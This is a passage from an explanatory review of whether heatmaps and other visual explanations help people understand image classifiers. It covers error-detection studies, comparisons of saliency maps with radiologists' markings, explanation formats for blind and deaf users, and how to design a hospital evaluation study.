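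How much heatmaps helped also depended on whether the model was right. In tasks about the model, they helped mostly when its output was wrong, because they could show why. They helped in tasks about the image only when the output was right, because they could then point people to useful evidence.

Distorting the heatmaps usually had little effect on performance. Müller suggests that many of the tasks didn't depend on location, in which case even a perfect heatmap couldn't have helped. The review included studies regardless of quality, and only 53 per cent of them reported statistical tests. Its percentages count results and don't measure how large the benefits were.

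### Trust in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help people notice errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a classifier's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

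With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. They did somewhat better with ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a photograph with patches from its training images, accepting 73.2 per cent of its correct predictions and 53.6 per cent of its wrong ones.

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier's prediction was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

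Kim and colleagues found that people accepted most wrong predictions, and they conclude that explanations create trust even when a prediction is wrong. The study doesn't show that the explanations caused this, because no group judged the predictions without them. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. Other studies in Müller's review provide better evidence, since heatmaps in those studies made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate.

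Another weakness of the ProtoPNet results, according to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), is that *HIVE* hid the strength of each match and sorted the patches by class, so participants did not see the process the classifier follows.

### Examples, drawings and words

Müller found 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the heatmaps did worse in 76 per cent of them. Researchers often design such comparisons to promote a new method, so this figure probably exaggerates the difference. Combining heatmaps with information about what the model had recognised, such as similar example images, helped in every study that tried it. Researchers don't yet know whether generated images would work better than real examples.

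*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* asked 240 people to work out which attributes a biased model used. The simpler approach of showing them various images with the model's predictions helped more than concept-based explanations did.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaced heatmaps with line drawings of the features associated with a label, such as the raised eyebrows of a surprised face. People interpreted the drawings faster than heatmaps, and drawings of skin lesions better helped people without medical training make diagnoses. However, the system adjusts each drawing to resemble both the photograph and the predicted label. If the classifier wrongly predicts "surprised", the face may look more surprised in the drawing than in the photograph, which could make the error harder to notice.

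People can detect errors more easily when they can check the evidence themselves. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about documents and highlights where it found the answer. Participants reliably told its right answers from its wrong ones, and could often find the correct answer from the highlighted regions alone. They could read the highlighted text, whereas few people can identify a bird from a highlighted wing. Reading the highlighted text lets people check the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used that text.

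*DEXTER* (2025) tested written explanations by having 100 people assess reports about two versions of a classifier, one trained with gender bias and one without. The unbiased version matters because a persuasive report might convince people of a bias that doesn't exist. A smaller study, *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), let 24 people explore heatmaps, concepts and example patches for a bird classifier. Interaction helped them reach relevant information quickly, but also created new difficulties.

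Some recent studies don't measure what people learned about the model. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named the object in a picture that showed only the highlighted parts, then chose the clearest heatmap. A heatmap that highlighted the object would do well even if the model had used the background. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the classification, which are both questions about plausibility.

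A task with a correct answer can have the same problem. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw five images for which three models gave identical answers, and had to pick the most accurate model using only the explanations. But the researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. Participants could therefore succeed by picking the model whose explanations looked most sensible, but that strategy would fail when a bad model has a plausible heatmap.

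### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often compare a heatmap with an expert's outline of the disease. One measure is their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Another is the hit rate, the fraction of images in which the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the outline.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used both measures to test seven heatmap methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in the July 2022 version of the preprint, its average overlap was 26.6 per cent worse than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse.

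The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular shapes, perhaps because each cell of its coarse grid covers about 143 by 143 pixels of a full-size X-ray. It could also miss the location when the classifier was accurate. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the outline only 35.7 per cent of the time.

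None of these figures measures faithfulness, because the radiologists marked where the disease was and not what the model used. Suppose a model detects lung lesions, and some of the X-rays also have a pen mark:

| What the model uses | Is the heatmap faithful? | What the heatmap highlights | Does it match the outline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Yes | Lesion | Yes |
| Pen mark | Yes | Pen mark | No |
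| Lesion | No | Collarbone | No |
| Pen mark | No | Lesion | Yes |

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor agreement could come from the model, the heatmap method or both. They call a hospital rejecting a good model because of a bad heatmap a "nightmare scenario". The last row of the table is arguably worse, since the hospital would accept a model that relies on pen marks. Agreement with experts measures whether the location is accurate, and at most whether the explanation is plausible. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model's input, as in the deletion tests on breast MRI scans.

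Later work has continued to use these outlines. *MedicalPatchNet* reports hit rates for a classifier designed so that its explanations come from patches of the X-ray. The classifier was about as accurate as a standard one on the same ten findings, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908. If its maps do follow directly from how it computes the answer, a map in the wrong place is more likely to be due to an error in the model, though the hit rate alone can't establish that.

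Few medical studies test whether explanations help doctors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies and found that five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, while nine measured them in some way. None tested the effect on the people reading the scans or on their workflow. In other areas of medicine, Müller found that heatmaps usually didn't improve experts' diagnoses. In one study, heatmaps helped physicians when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

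### Explanations for blind and deaf users

The heatmaps, examples and drawings in these studies all depend on sight, so the results don't show what would help blind users. The L-MAC listening test has the same limitation for deaf users. The formats below are therefore suggestions that need testing with the people who would use them.

A blind user could read a description of a heatmap with a screen reader. "The heatmap highlights the bird" would be of little use because it omits how much the bird affected the score. A better description would be "Covering the bird's breast lowers the robin score from 0.90 to 0.35, and covering the fence lowers it to 0.86". If a vision-language model writes the description, someone should check it against the measurements, since the model may add unsupported details.

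Sound could convey the shape of a heatmap to a blind user, for example with a tone that rises as their finger moves towards a high-scoring area on a touchscreen. The device would also have to name the object under the finger, or the user would know where the important area was but not what it showed. For an audio model, the user can listen to the explanation clip directly.

A labelled timeline, with entries such as "dog bark, 2.1 to 2.8 seconds; removing it lowers the score by 0.70", would be easier for a deaf user to use than a spectrogram. The label may not show what mattered about the bark, such as its pitch or the echo around it, so the spectrogram should remain available. People with some hearing may want the audio clip as well.

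Researchers can test these formats with the same prediction and error-detection tasks. The comparison group should also consist of blind or deaf people, who would receive the model's output and score without the explanation. Comparing blind participants with sighted ones would mix the effect of the format with other differences between the groups.

### Designing a study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps help radiologists notice when a pneumonia model is wrong.

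**Task.** Each radiologist sees an X-ray and the model's answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. This matches how the hospital would use the model. A prediction task would better test whether radiologists had learned how the model behaves. *VisionLogic* uses such a task. Participants see explanations during training, then predict the model's outputs without them in the test.

One control group should see the X-ray and the answer with no heatmap. Another should see uninformative heatmaps, in case any coloured overlay makes people look more carefully. The group without heatmaps is essential because people could do better with real heatmaps than with uninformative ones even if the real ones don't help. In a prediction study with 1,150 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* found that people did worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

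**Wrong predictions.** The test needs enough wrong answers to measure how often people accept them. Suppose radiologists without heatmaps accept 80 per cent of the model's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, while those with heatmaps accept 90 and 75 per cent:

| Share of model answers that are right | Correct decisions without heatmaps | Correct decisions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
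| 90% | 76% | 83.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 57.5% |

When most of the answers are right, the heatmaps seem to help, but only because they make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90 per cent. The hospital should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

**Sample size.** For two separate groups, a common formula for the number of people needed in each is

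n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the difference the study should be able to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent threshold. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points and the groups differed by 5.6, which gives 61 people per group. They had 32, so a repeat of the same size would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

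Recruiting that many radiologists is hard. The hospital could instead have each radiologist judge some X-rays with heatmaps and others without, assigned at random. This usually needs fewer radiologists because it compares each one with themselves, but nobody should see the same X-ray twice.

**Measures.** The main result should be the change in how often radiologists accept wrong answers, reported with the change in how often they accept right ones. Ratings are a poor substitute. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. In *HIVE*, participants rated their own understanding lower after seeing how they had scored. The hospital can still ask which display radiologists preferred, since they may ignore one they dislike, but it should do so after the task and report the answers separately.
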